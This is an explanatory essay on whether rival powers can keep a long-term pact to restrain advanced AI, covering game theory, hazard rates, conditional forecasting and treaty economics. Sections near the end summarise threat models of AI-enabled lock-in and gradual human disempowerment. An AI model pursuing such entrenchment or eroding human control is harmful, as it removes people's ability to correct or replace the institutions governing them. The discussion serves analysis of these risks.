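# Can humanity coordinate for decades? Lasting cooperation, AI forecasts and the chance of collapse before 2050

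## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Sustained coordination is joint action that parties with partly opposed interests keep up for decades, even though each could gain for a time by leaving. Arms-control treaties, fishing quotas and military alliances depend on it. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study why some of these arrangements last, and forecasters have to guess whether new ones will.

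Suppose five rival powers are considering a pact to hold back one technology for thirty years. The technology would be very profitable, and all five governments think it could kill a great many people. Can they keep the pact for the whole term, through changes of government and shifts in relative power? People now ask this about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most or all human intellectual work. Anyone forecasting when the technology will arrive needs some answer, because leaving the pact out amounts to assuming that it fails or never comes. The forecast also needs to include the chance that civilisation stays intact, since thirty years is long enough for a war or a pandemic to break up one of the five states, or civilisation as a whole.

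### Matching and holding back

Some joint action lasts because nobody wants to leave. When everyone else drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left causes a crash and gains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis of such cases. In the simplest version, two people each pick one of two options, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Once they have settled on the same option, neither has a reason to switch. This is pure coordination. When it fails, the cause is usually missing information, as when two friends agree to meet at "the cathedral" and may go to different cathedrals.

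The five powers have a harder problem, because each would do best if the other four held back and it alone went ahead. The standard model of this cooperation problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised in 1950. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. With two powers in place of the prisoners and made-up payoffs, it looks like this (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

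| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so if each government picks its better move, both get 1 when they could have had 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone, the reward for joint cooperation, the punishment for joint defection, and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. To defect is to break an agreement for one's own gain, openly or in secret.

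Real people don't always behave as the table predicts. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect every time. The payoffs in the table may also be wrong. Suppose both governments came to believe that building the technology would endanger their own populations even if they won the race, so that the temptation payoff fell from 5 to 2. Then A would prefer to hold back as long as B did, and would build only for fear that B was building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable in a stag hunt, and the main difficulty is being sure what the other side will do. A dispute about how dangerous the technology is would therefore also be a dispute about which game the powers are in.

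Writers on the long-run future tend to use the single word "coordination" for all of this. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) report that catastrophic risk researchers who care about collective decisions typically speak of "coordination problems" and model them with the prisoner's dilemma. They find this too narrow, because the model usually has few players and fixed, explicit rules, and it draws attention to how groups fail rather than how they solve problems that no member could solve alone. The objection to fixed rules is a strong one over thirty years, since the players and the payoffs will both change. But a group that processes information very well can still contain a member who would rather cheat, and that conflict of interest is hard to set aside in a pact between rivals.

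### What changes when the group is larger

The pact is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls a constraint case, in which members contribute by refraining from something. The economist Vilfredo Pareto described the difficulty in 1916. Everyone gains if all refrain, but if one person doesn't, the community loses very little and that person gains far more than his share of the loss.

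A member of a larger group can lose more by cooperating, as a simple example shows. Five members each have one unit, which they can keep or put into a common pot. Whatever goes into the pot is tripled and divided equally among all five. A member who puts in one unit gets back 0.6 from it and so loses 0.4, whatever the others do. Yet each member ends with 3 units if all five contribute, and with 1 if none do. With a hundred members and the same tripling, a contributor gets back only 0.03 and loses 0.97.

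The economist Mancur Olson developed a general theory of this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A shared interest does not give anyone enough reason to act on it, because each person gets the benefit whether or not they contribute. Farmers who all want a tariff, for example, will each get the higher price even if they don't pay dues to the farm lobby. Olson's dictionary entry *Collective Action* (2008) restates the argument and gives two ways a group can overcome this problem. The group can be small enough that each member's conduct visibly affects the others, which gives them reason to bargain. Or it can have "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Olson adds that the member with the most at stake tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, as has happened in military alliances.

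The pact benefits from having only five governments. But those governments must also restrain many companies, investors and laboratories at home. Olson's second way out matters more for these actors, and a state can provide it through licences, fines and prison.

Brennan and Brooks, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, dispute Olson's claim about size. They argue that on more realistic assumptions, the incentive to defect grows with the number of members who cooperate, regardless of the group's total size. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that, under certain conditions, sustained shared resources without state regulation or private ownership.

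### Four tasks, and the one that binds

Twelve households share a well in a dry summer. They need a rule for how much water each may draw. Every household prefers some rule to none, but those with gardens want to divide the water by land and those with children want to divide it by the number of people. Once they have a rule, someone has to read the meters, and a household that takes more than its share has to lose something as a result. When two families move away, three arrive and the water drops by a metre, the old rule no longer fits and the households have to agree on a new one.

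Any lasting agreement involves four tasks: agreeing, verifying, enforcing and renewing. Drivers who all keep to the right can mostly do without verifying and enforcing. The political scientist Arthur Stein drew the same distinction for states in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). In his account, coordination is self-enforcing because a state that departs from the common practice immediately harms itself. Collaboration, his term for the remedy in prisoner's-dilemma cases, needs mechanisms to detect cheating and secure compliance. Renewing matters more the longer an agreement runs. A two-year truce can do without it, but a thirty-year pact will probably have to adapt to new members, new leaders and a technology that its drafters did not foresee.

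Now suppose the well's meters stop working. Doubling the fine for overuse would change nothing, because nobody would know whom to fine, but repairing the meters would help. Verification is then the binding constraint. This means that it is the factor currently limiting the result, so relaxing it alone would improve the result. Once the meters work, the size of the fine may become the binding constraint.

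The idea comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used it to argue against giving poor countries long lists of reforms. They proposed ranking obstacles by how much welfare would rise if a government eased each one slightly, which can produce a very different order from ranking them by size. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax would do almost nothing for growth if firms there see little worth investing in. Harvard's Growth Lab, which applies the method in practice, looks for the binding constraint partly by checking prices, because whatever holds growth back is usually scarce and therefore expensive.

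Hausmann and his co-authors warn that easing one obstacle can aggravate another, enough that a reform that looks plainly good leaves people worse off. They expect this to matter less where the direct benefit is large, so they start with the tightest constraint. Cooperation between great powers could therefore be difficult, valuable and scarce without being what limits humanity's prospects. This would be the case if some other shortage, say of technical knowledge about how to make the technology safe, would produce the same bad outcome even under perfect cooperation.

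### What thirty years does to small risks

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that something still standing comes to an end. If λ never changes, a population of agreements shrinks by the same fraction in each equal stretch of time, and the share that survives for t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt).

At a hazard of 2% a year, about 55% survive thirty years (exp(−0.6)). At 5%, about 22% do (exp(−1.5)). Multiplying 0.98 or 0.95 by itself thirty times gives nearly the same results. These rates are illustrations, not measurements of how long treaties or states have lasted. Because small yearly risks accumulate, a pact needs a hazard of about 0.35% a year to have a 90% chance of lasting thirty years.

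If a single departure would end the pact, and the five powers decide independently, their hazards add up. If each member has a 1% yearly chance of leaving, the pact's hazard is about 5% a year. For the pact's hazard to be 0.35%, each member's would have to be about 0.07%. Independence is doubtful, since one crisis can drive several members out together. The total must also include endings that involve no defection, such as the break-up of a member state.

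The formula assumes a constant hazard, so a pact in its twenty-ninth year is as likely to collapse within the year as a new one. The risk may instead fall with age, as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the arrangement, or rise, if the forbidden technology gets cheaper to build each year.

A group's failure rate can fall over time even if no single pact becomes safer, because the fragile ones tend to fail sooner. If half the pacts in a group have a yearly hazard of 2% and the other half 5%, about 39% of them survive thirty years, and about seven in ten survivors are from the lower-hazard half. The group's yearly failure rate has by then dropped from 3.5% to about 2.9%.

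Hazard rates also affect cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, observed that playing a game repeatedly with no known last round is equivalent to playing it with a fixed chance of stopping after each round. That chance is a hazard rate. The higher it is, the less future rounds are worth, and the less a player risks by defecting now. So a government that expects the pact to fail within a few years has more reason to leave first, and if all five governments expect this, they can cause the failure themselves.

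### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated assumption is true. An unconditional forecast already counts every way the world might go, slowdowns, wars and disasters included. To get from the first kind to the second, a forecaster weights each conditional probability by the chance of its condition:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

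where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose X is "the technology exists by the end of 2050" and A is "the pact is in force until then". In this invented example, a forecaster gives X a 60% chance without a lasting pact and a 20% chance with one, since a country outside the pact might build the technology anyway. She gives the pact a 30% chance of lasting, so her unconditional forecast for X is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 48%. A colleague who shares both conditional forecasts but gives the pact an 80% chance arrives at 28%. They disagree only about politics, but someone who saw only the 48% and the 28% might think they disagree about engineering. Comparing the colleague's 28% with the forecaster's 60% would also be misleading, because the 28% is unconditional and the 60% assumes there is no lasting pact.

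A conditional forecast also differs from a prediction of what would happen if somebody brought about the condition. Worlds in which five rivals keep a pact for decades are probably calmer to begin with, so if war is rarer in them, both the pact and the calm that made it possible are part of the reason.

### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities, usually define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population is over 800 million people. Collapse is a large, fast and lasting loss of population, production or political order across much of the world, short of extinction. Extinction means no humans are left alive. Yang and Sandberg use "global catastrophic risks" for the broad field and "existential risks" for the part concerned with events that could lead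 to human extinction.

Catastrophe and collapse overlap, but an event can be one without being the other. A pandemic that killed 12% of humanity in three years while most governments went on functioning would be a catastrophe but not a collapse. A breakdown of trade and public order across several continents, with the deaths spread over twenty years, could be a collapse without meeting the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Collapse is also the hardest of the three to put a probability on, because "large", "fast" and "lasting" have no agreed thresholds, and two careful forecasters can reach different estimates simply because they set them differently.

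The distinction between catastrophe and collapse matters for the five powers because all five governments may survive a catastrophe and still be able to keep or break the pact. A collapse may leave no one to verify anything, and the technology may then stay unbuilt for decades only because nobody can build it.

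## Is coordination the factor that limits humanity's future?

Some writers on the long-run future think that failures to cooperate are the main threat to it. Others think the difficulty is exaggerated, that knowledge and good values are scarcer than cooperation, or that advanced AI could make cooperation far easier to sustain. One way to compare these views is to imagine that any people or states who would all gain from an agreement could reach, verify, enforce and renew it without difficulty, while their knowledge and wishes stayed the same. If humanity's prospects would then be much better, coordination is the main factor limiting them.

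### An urn with a black ball in it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck, and he points out that people cannot un-invent things.

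His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but the physics could have been different. Secrecy would then have failed, because other physicists would have found the same method. Among billions of people, some would have used it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

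The vulnerable world hypothesis is the general version of this worry. If technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
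- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

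The paper sorts possible black balls by how the damage comes about. Free coordination would deal with some of them and leave others untouched:

| Scenario | How the damage comes about | If coordination were free |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | A few people with destructive motives get the means of mass killing | States could all agree to police the technology, but the would-be killers would join no agreement |
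| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first | The states would agree not to attack, and most of the danger would go |
| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | A great many people each do slight damage because it pays them | They would agree to stop, and most of the danger would go |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | A technology carries a danger that nobody has foreseen, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | Very little, because everyone would still agree to go ahead |

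The result for Type-0 follows from the definition. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if well-coordinated actors would also have gone ahead, wrongly expecting the benefits to outweigh the harms. His example of such an error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Scientists could have made a similar mistake before the first nuclear test in 1945, when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and a treaty would not have helped.

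Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to restrict technology. Halting technological development altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more promising, but it may only delay the danger. Another way is to change people's motives. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how few such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology.

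That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines the policing as a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software looks for suspicious activity in real time. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He gives no overall verdict on whether the protection is worth these dangers.

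Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball is in sight to cooperate, because international agreements can take decades, while the warning could be as short as hours or days. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. This point about timing is his best argument for treating coordination as the limit, since even a good agreement is useless if it comes after the disaster.

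A world that left the semi-anarchic condition might become a singleton, a world with one decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom hypothesized that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. The term covers both democratic world governments and dictatorships, so even if the hypothesis is true, the result could be good or bad.

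### Competition that destroys what the competitors value

A civilisation could also lose most of what it cares about without any disaster. Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes rats that arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. When their numbers grow and food runs short, some rats give up art to spend more time foraging, and they are more likely to survive than the rest. After enough generations no rat makes art, although none wanted that outcome.

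Alexander calls this kind of situation a multipolar trap. Competitors who want one thing can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest follow or drop out. Eventually everyone is in about the same relative position as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. He finds this pattern in military spending, sweatshop wages, and families who take on a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools.

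Alexander lists four things that have limited the damage from these traps: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that firms and politicians succeed partly by satisfying customers and voters, and coordination. Technology could weaken the first three. Minds that can copy themselves could multiply until they use up all spare resources. Machines don't need sleep, which is a physical limit on human work. Once machines do all work better than people, people have nothing to offer as workers and little to spend as customers. A community that agrees to opt out of competition still has to compete with everyone outside it. Alexander therefore wants a single "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and can suppress all competition.

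In the human cases, effortless coordination would change almost everything, since nearly everyone in a multipolar trap would, by definition, vote to leave it. It is less clear how many real situations are like this. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, objects that the essay seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outlook would be much brighter if they were only 95% selfish.

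A calculation in Bostrom's paper suggests when that small difference would matter. It concerns an action that saves anyone who takes it some percentage of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2%, that would prevent disaster only where the saving is between 1% and 2%. A little kindness may therefore help a lot when the temptation is small, as it often is in everyday life, but much less when a technology is very profitable.

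### The case that cooperation is easier than it looks

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people worried about AI gave up on cooperation too early. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a community that would try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but considered getting people to slow down absurdly ambitious. She has no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, though her first guess is "probably".

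She points out that societies already hold back many valuable technologies, such as human cloning, out of caution or ethical concern, sometimes with no explicit agreement between countries. People also often coordinate their behaviour without a central authority. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone would benefit from it, and few people wear Victorian dress, though many find it attractive, because it would look odd.

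Grace also argues that the supposed arms race over AI may be a different game. In her version of an arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone, so building is always the better move. The game changes if any building also brings a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each side loses 10. If the other side holds back, building gives −1 on average and holding back gives 0. If the other side builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. Each side does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

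The same payoffs show where one game turns into another. If p is the chance that building destroys everything, a side that builds alone can expect

9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p,

which is negative once p exceeds 45%. Up to that point the game is an arms race. From 45% to 90% it is a stag hunt, and above 90% neither side would build whatever the other did.

Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gives AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. With her payoffs, that risk still leads to an arms race. But as she notes, those payoffs are made up, and extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building. If the loss is 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worth 9 − 110p, and the threshold falls to about 8%. Whether rivals have a reason to race can therefore depend on both how much weight their leaders give to extinction and how likely they think it is.

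Grace's more detailed model lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one scenario, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the value of one side's safety work carries over to the other. A side that puts all its effort into safety cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. That is still its best choice in the model, because its work brings the rival halfway to being safe. Grace calls these models flawed and uses them mainly to show that intuition is a poor guide here.

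If Grace is right, effortless coordination would change less than Bostrom or Alexander would expect. Where building AI is bad for the builder, the outcome depends mainly on whether people share an accurate view of the danger. Grace thinks persuading them is fairly easy. Her evidence is the surveys and her own conversations with strangers, including taxi drivers and a make-up artist, which is weak support for a claim about governments.

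### When doubts about feasibility settle the policy

In January 2024 H.F., a contributor to a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), asked why humanity could not simply accept its traditional condition. H.F. imagined more than about 10,000 years in which nobody develops human-level AI, uploads a mind or greatly extends human life, and asked readers to focus on the philosophy and set aside whether AI development could be stopped in practice.

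By 15 January the author, H.F., had added a note. After discussions with readers and others, H.F. no longer thought that permanently stalling technological progress was realistic, and doubted that even a long pause in AI development was feasible. H.F. stopped treating the policy as an option after becoming less confident that people could carry it out, but did not withdraw the moral case for it.

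The doubt is easy to understand given the period H.F. had in mind. A pact with the same 0.35% chance of failing every year has a 90% chance of lasting thirty years, but practically no chance of lasting 10,000. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of failing would have to be about one in 95,000 each year. Someone can reject a permanent pause on these grounds and still think a pause of ten or thirty years is worth attempting.

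Effortless coordination would remove this obstacle, but the ban would probably still not happen, because most people in the debate do not want it. H.F. reports that most effective altruists the author had talked to saw a future under such a ban as undesirable, and that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for shutting down advanced AI training, would not say that human-level AI should never exist. People in the debate disagree about what a good future contains, and a verification system cannot resolve that disagreement.

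### Knowledge, values and collective intelligence

The philosopher William MacAskill puts values near the centre of the problem. His *Better Futures* essays (2025) separate the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the value it could. The expected value is then 8% of what is possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value a surviving civilisation achieves would raise it to 16%. MacAskill thinks a world can avoid every catastrophe and still miss most of what it could have achieved, for example by making a moral mistake that nobody notices.

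Effortless coordination would help people get what they want, even when they want the wrong thing. It would help more where groups want different things, since each could trade what matters little to it for what matters a lot. The obstacles may also be connected. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, argue that without a high degree of cooperation, rivals have to spend part of their resources on staying militarily and economically competitive, or lose to those who do. That leaves less for creating the world they value. In that case, cooperation is necessary but not sufficient for a very good future.

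Yang and Sandberg find the usual focus on coordination too narrow and would start with how groups process information. In experiments they describe, small groups did many kinds of task, from brainstorming to moral reasoning, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than their individual skill. They also cite a prediction market, where people bet on future events, that forecast disease rates more accurately than an extrapolation of past trends.

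Better judgement of this kind is needed against a Type-0 danger, where everyone is willing to cooperate but nobody has seen the problem. It would also help in Grace's middle range, where rivals need to know which game they are in. But results from small groups with a shared task may not apply to governments that have reasons to mislead each other.

The economist Robin Hanson regards strong global coordination as a danger in itself. Rivalry between societies lets better institutions displace worse ones, and a world under one set of rules could lose that check and decay with no outside society to replace it. Hanson and Alexander both picture a future of intense competition between copyable minds, but Hanson does not share Alexander's view that it would be a nightmare. He thinks effortless coordination could make the future worse if people used it to shut down competition they did not realise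 they needed.

Bostrom concedes part of this when he warns that global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity and create a single point of failure. His answer is to limit institutions to preventing great-power war or regulating black-ball technologies, without requiring them to make states cooperate on much else. That answers Hanson only if the institutions stay narrow, and an authority strong enough to compel every state on one subject might be hard to keep out of others.

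### Whether AI could make cooperation permanent

Every argument so far has assumed that coordination stays about as hard as it is now. Clarke and Whittlestone collect reasons to think AI could make it easier or harder. AI could help rivals share information truthfully and write commitments that take effect only if others commit too, for instance on nuclear disarmament. It could also help a state find its opponent's hidden nuclear launch sites, or speed up military decisions so much that mistakes become more likely.

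*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They use AGI to mean AI able to do essentially all relevant human work. An institution has a 90% chance of lasting a million years if its chance of ending stays at about one in ten million each year. Their argument that this is possible has three steps.

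1. **The goals survive unchanged.** Founders die and later generations reinterpret what they wrote. A digital record can be very detailed, and error correction across many copies can keep it exact. It might even include simulated minds that can answer questions about what the founders meant.
2. **Successors stay faithful.** Human institutions have to recruit new people who may not share the old aims. An AI institution could copy systems that already pursue its goals and check new ones against the record. This step requires that someone has solved the problem of getting AI to pursue intended goals at all.
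3. **Nothing from outside breaks the institution.** Copies in many places protect against natural disasters. Rivals are harder to deal with, and the institution would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, or enough strength to defeat everyone else.

If all three hold, AI would make agreements easy to verify, enforce and renew, but reaching them would remain a problem. Free coordination would then matter enormously while powers were deciding what to set up, and very little afterwards. The limit would be temporary in that sense, but its end would not necessarily be good. The institution could preserve a fair settlement between many groups or a totalitarian regime, which is one of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples of lock-in. It would also preserve any mistake in the original goals, which makes Hanson's worry considerably more serious.

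Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expect AI to reduce people's control over institutions. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and firms have needed workers and customers, so both have had to take some account of what people want. As AI takes over more of the work, this dependence weakens, and people can lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Losses in one area can add to losses in another, as when companies that employ few people use their wealth to shape laws. Elections and property rights might continue but give people less and less control.

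This is partly the kind of coordination failure Alexander describes. A firm or state that keeps people in charge after machines have become better at the job loses ground to one that doesn't. If people could coordinate freely, they could agree to keep control, but only while they still had bargaining power.

The two papers are compatible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what someone could build with AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, while Kulveit and colleagues describe what may happen if competition continues unchecked. Human influence could decline for decades, and whichever institutions then held power could make their position permanent. In that case, people would have to agree on what they want to preserve before they lose the power to insist on it.

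## How agreements between rivals hold or break down

Suppose the five powers have signed their thirty-year pact. No higher authority can punish a member that breaks it, so it will last only if each government continues to expect to do better by complying than by cheating. Game theory gives conditions for this, and laboratory experiments show how closely real people's behavior matches the theory.

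### How much the future has to count

Suppose two of the powers have the same payoffs as before: 5 for building alone (T), 3 for joint restraint (R) and 1 for a joint race (P). If they choose between building and restraint every year, a government that builds now may lose the other's restraint in every later year.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A payoff two years away then counts for δ², and so on. Suppose each government holds back until the other builds, and from then on builds every year. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". If both keep the pact, each gets R every year, which is worth

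R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A government that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the pact is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. So a government that values next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to cheat.

That condition looks easy to satisfy. The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that the pact will still exist next year. If a president has a 10% chance of losing office each year, cares nothing about what happens afterwards, and gives the pact a 5% chance of collapsing for other reasons, her δ is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

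But the calculation assumes that the other side notices the cheating within a year. If it takes k years, the cheat collects T for k years before payoffs fall to P, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The president's δ is just high enough for k = 4, which requires at least 0.84, but too low for k = 5, which requires at least 0.87. Slower detection therefore makes cheating the better choice for her, even though her patience and the penalty haven't changed.

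Faster detection can also help sustain cooperation more than a harsher penalty. With a four-year lag, cutting the cheat's later payoff from 1 to 0 lowers the required δ from 0.84 to 0.80. Keeping that payoff at 1 but cutting the lag to two years lowers it to 0.71.

The formula also assumes that the others can still punish the cheat once they find out. If three years of secret work gave a country a lead nobody could take away, its payoff would not fall to P afterwards, and detection in the fourth year would be useless however patient everyone was. For advanced AI, inspectors would need to notice forbidden use of chips before the cheat gained such a lead.

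Under grim trigger, one false alarm also ends cooperation for good. A milder rule is to build for a fixed number of years after a violation and then return to restraint. With these payoffs, one year of punishment deters only a government that values next year as much as this one. Two years deter any government for which δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.62. A pact can therefore survive some mistakes if its members are fairly patient. Even when these conditions hold, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because building every year is also stable if each side expects the other to do it.

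### One member is enough

A pact with more members has more governments that could break it. If each of n members breaks out in a given year with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 2%, this is about 10% for five members and 33% for twenty.

An agreement can break down even when no party is greedy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want what is best for everyone but judge it with some error. Any of them can take an action that affects them all, and each acts if it estimates the action's value to be positive. A harmful action is therefore taken if even one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial, which becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

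In one of the paper's examples, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. Another example has twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. With the same numbers, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 97%.

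For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting that a few would do little harm. They became a pest that destroyed large areas of farmland. A government might likewise leave the pact because it sincerely believes it can build the technology safely, for everyone's benefit.

The same arithmetic applies when a pact needs every government's approval to start. If five governments must ratify it and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that it comes into force is 59%. Bostrom and colleagues treat one member's power to block a joint action as the reverse case of one member's power to act alone.

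The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to. They can share evidence, defer to the group, or raise their own threshold for acting. In one version of the model, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, an agent who knows that three others could also act should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1, rather than above 0.

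*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, notes the paper's authors' concession that history does not support the principle. A rule against acting alone would also have held back people who were right when everyone around them was wrong. I think this objection is weaker against a pact on a technology that could kill many people, because one mistake might be irreversible. The formula's assumption that governments make errors independently is a bigger problem for the numbers. Governments that read the same intelligence and consult the same scientists will tend to make the same errors, so twenty of them may be less dangerous than the formula suggests.

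### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett studies treaties on shared resources such as fish stocks and the ozone layer. He argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that staying in must serve each member's own interest, because states can refuse to join and can leave after giving notice.

Results about repeated games, called folk theorems, show that threats of later punishment can sustain any feasible outcome if players are patient enough and expect to keep meeting. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that this assumes nobody renegotiates. Once a member has cheated, punishing it hurts the other members as well, so they have a reason to forgive it and start again. A government that foresees this has less reason to fear punishment if it cheats. Barrett notes that the usual result no longer holds when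 three or more players can renegotiate, and there may then be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation.

He also reports that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the gains from it are largest, a result he calls depressing. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of b. The members of an agreement cut pollution only if their combined benefit exceeds their combined cost.

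If b is 1, three members are enough to make cuts worthwhile, because each gets 3 in benefits for a cost of 2.5. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left is worse off too. That threat is credible, because stopping is in the interest of those who carry it out. But a fourth country gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. The treaty therefore stays at three members. Other values of b give:

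| Benefit of each cut to each country (b) | Members of the stable treaty | Total net gain from the treaty | Total net gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 2 | 35 | 175 |

Nearly every country joins a treaty when cuts bring little benefit, because the treaty is worthwhile only if nearly all of them take part. If cuts bring a large benefit, two of ten countries will keep making them alone, so the other eight have no reason to help and the treaty achieves only a fifth of what is possible. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two fuller models, one of them a repeated game with renegotiation. In both, treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

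High membership and good compliance are weak evidence that a treaty achieves much. Barrett accepts that states nearly always comply with the agreements they sign, but one explanation is that they agree to do what they would have done anyway. Countries negotiating by consensus can also get everyone to join by asking very little of each.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits substances that damage the ozone layer, encouraged countries to join by threatening to restrict trade with those that stayed out. The threat was credible because members would otherwise have lost production to non-members. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and this worked. Payments to poorer countries helped make the sanctions fair. Barrett doubts the method would work as well for climate change, where almost every traded product causes emissions.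 *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

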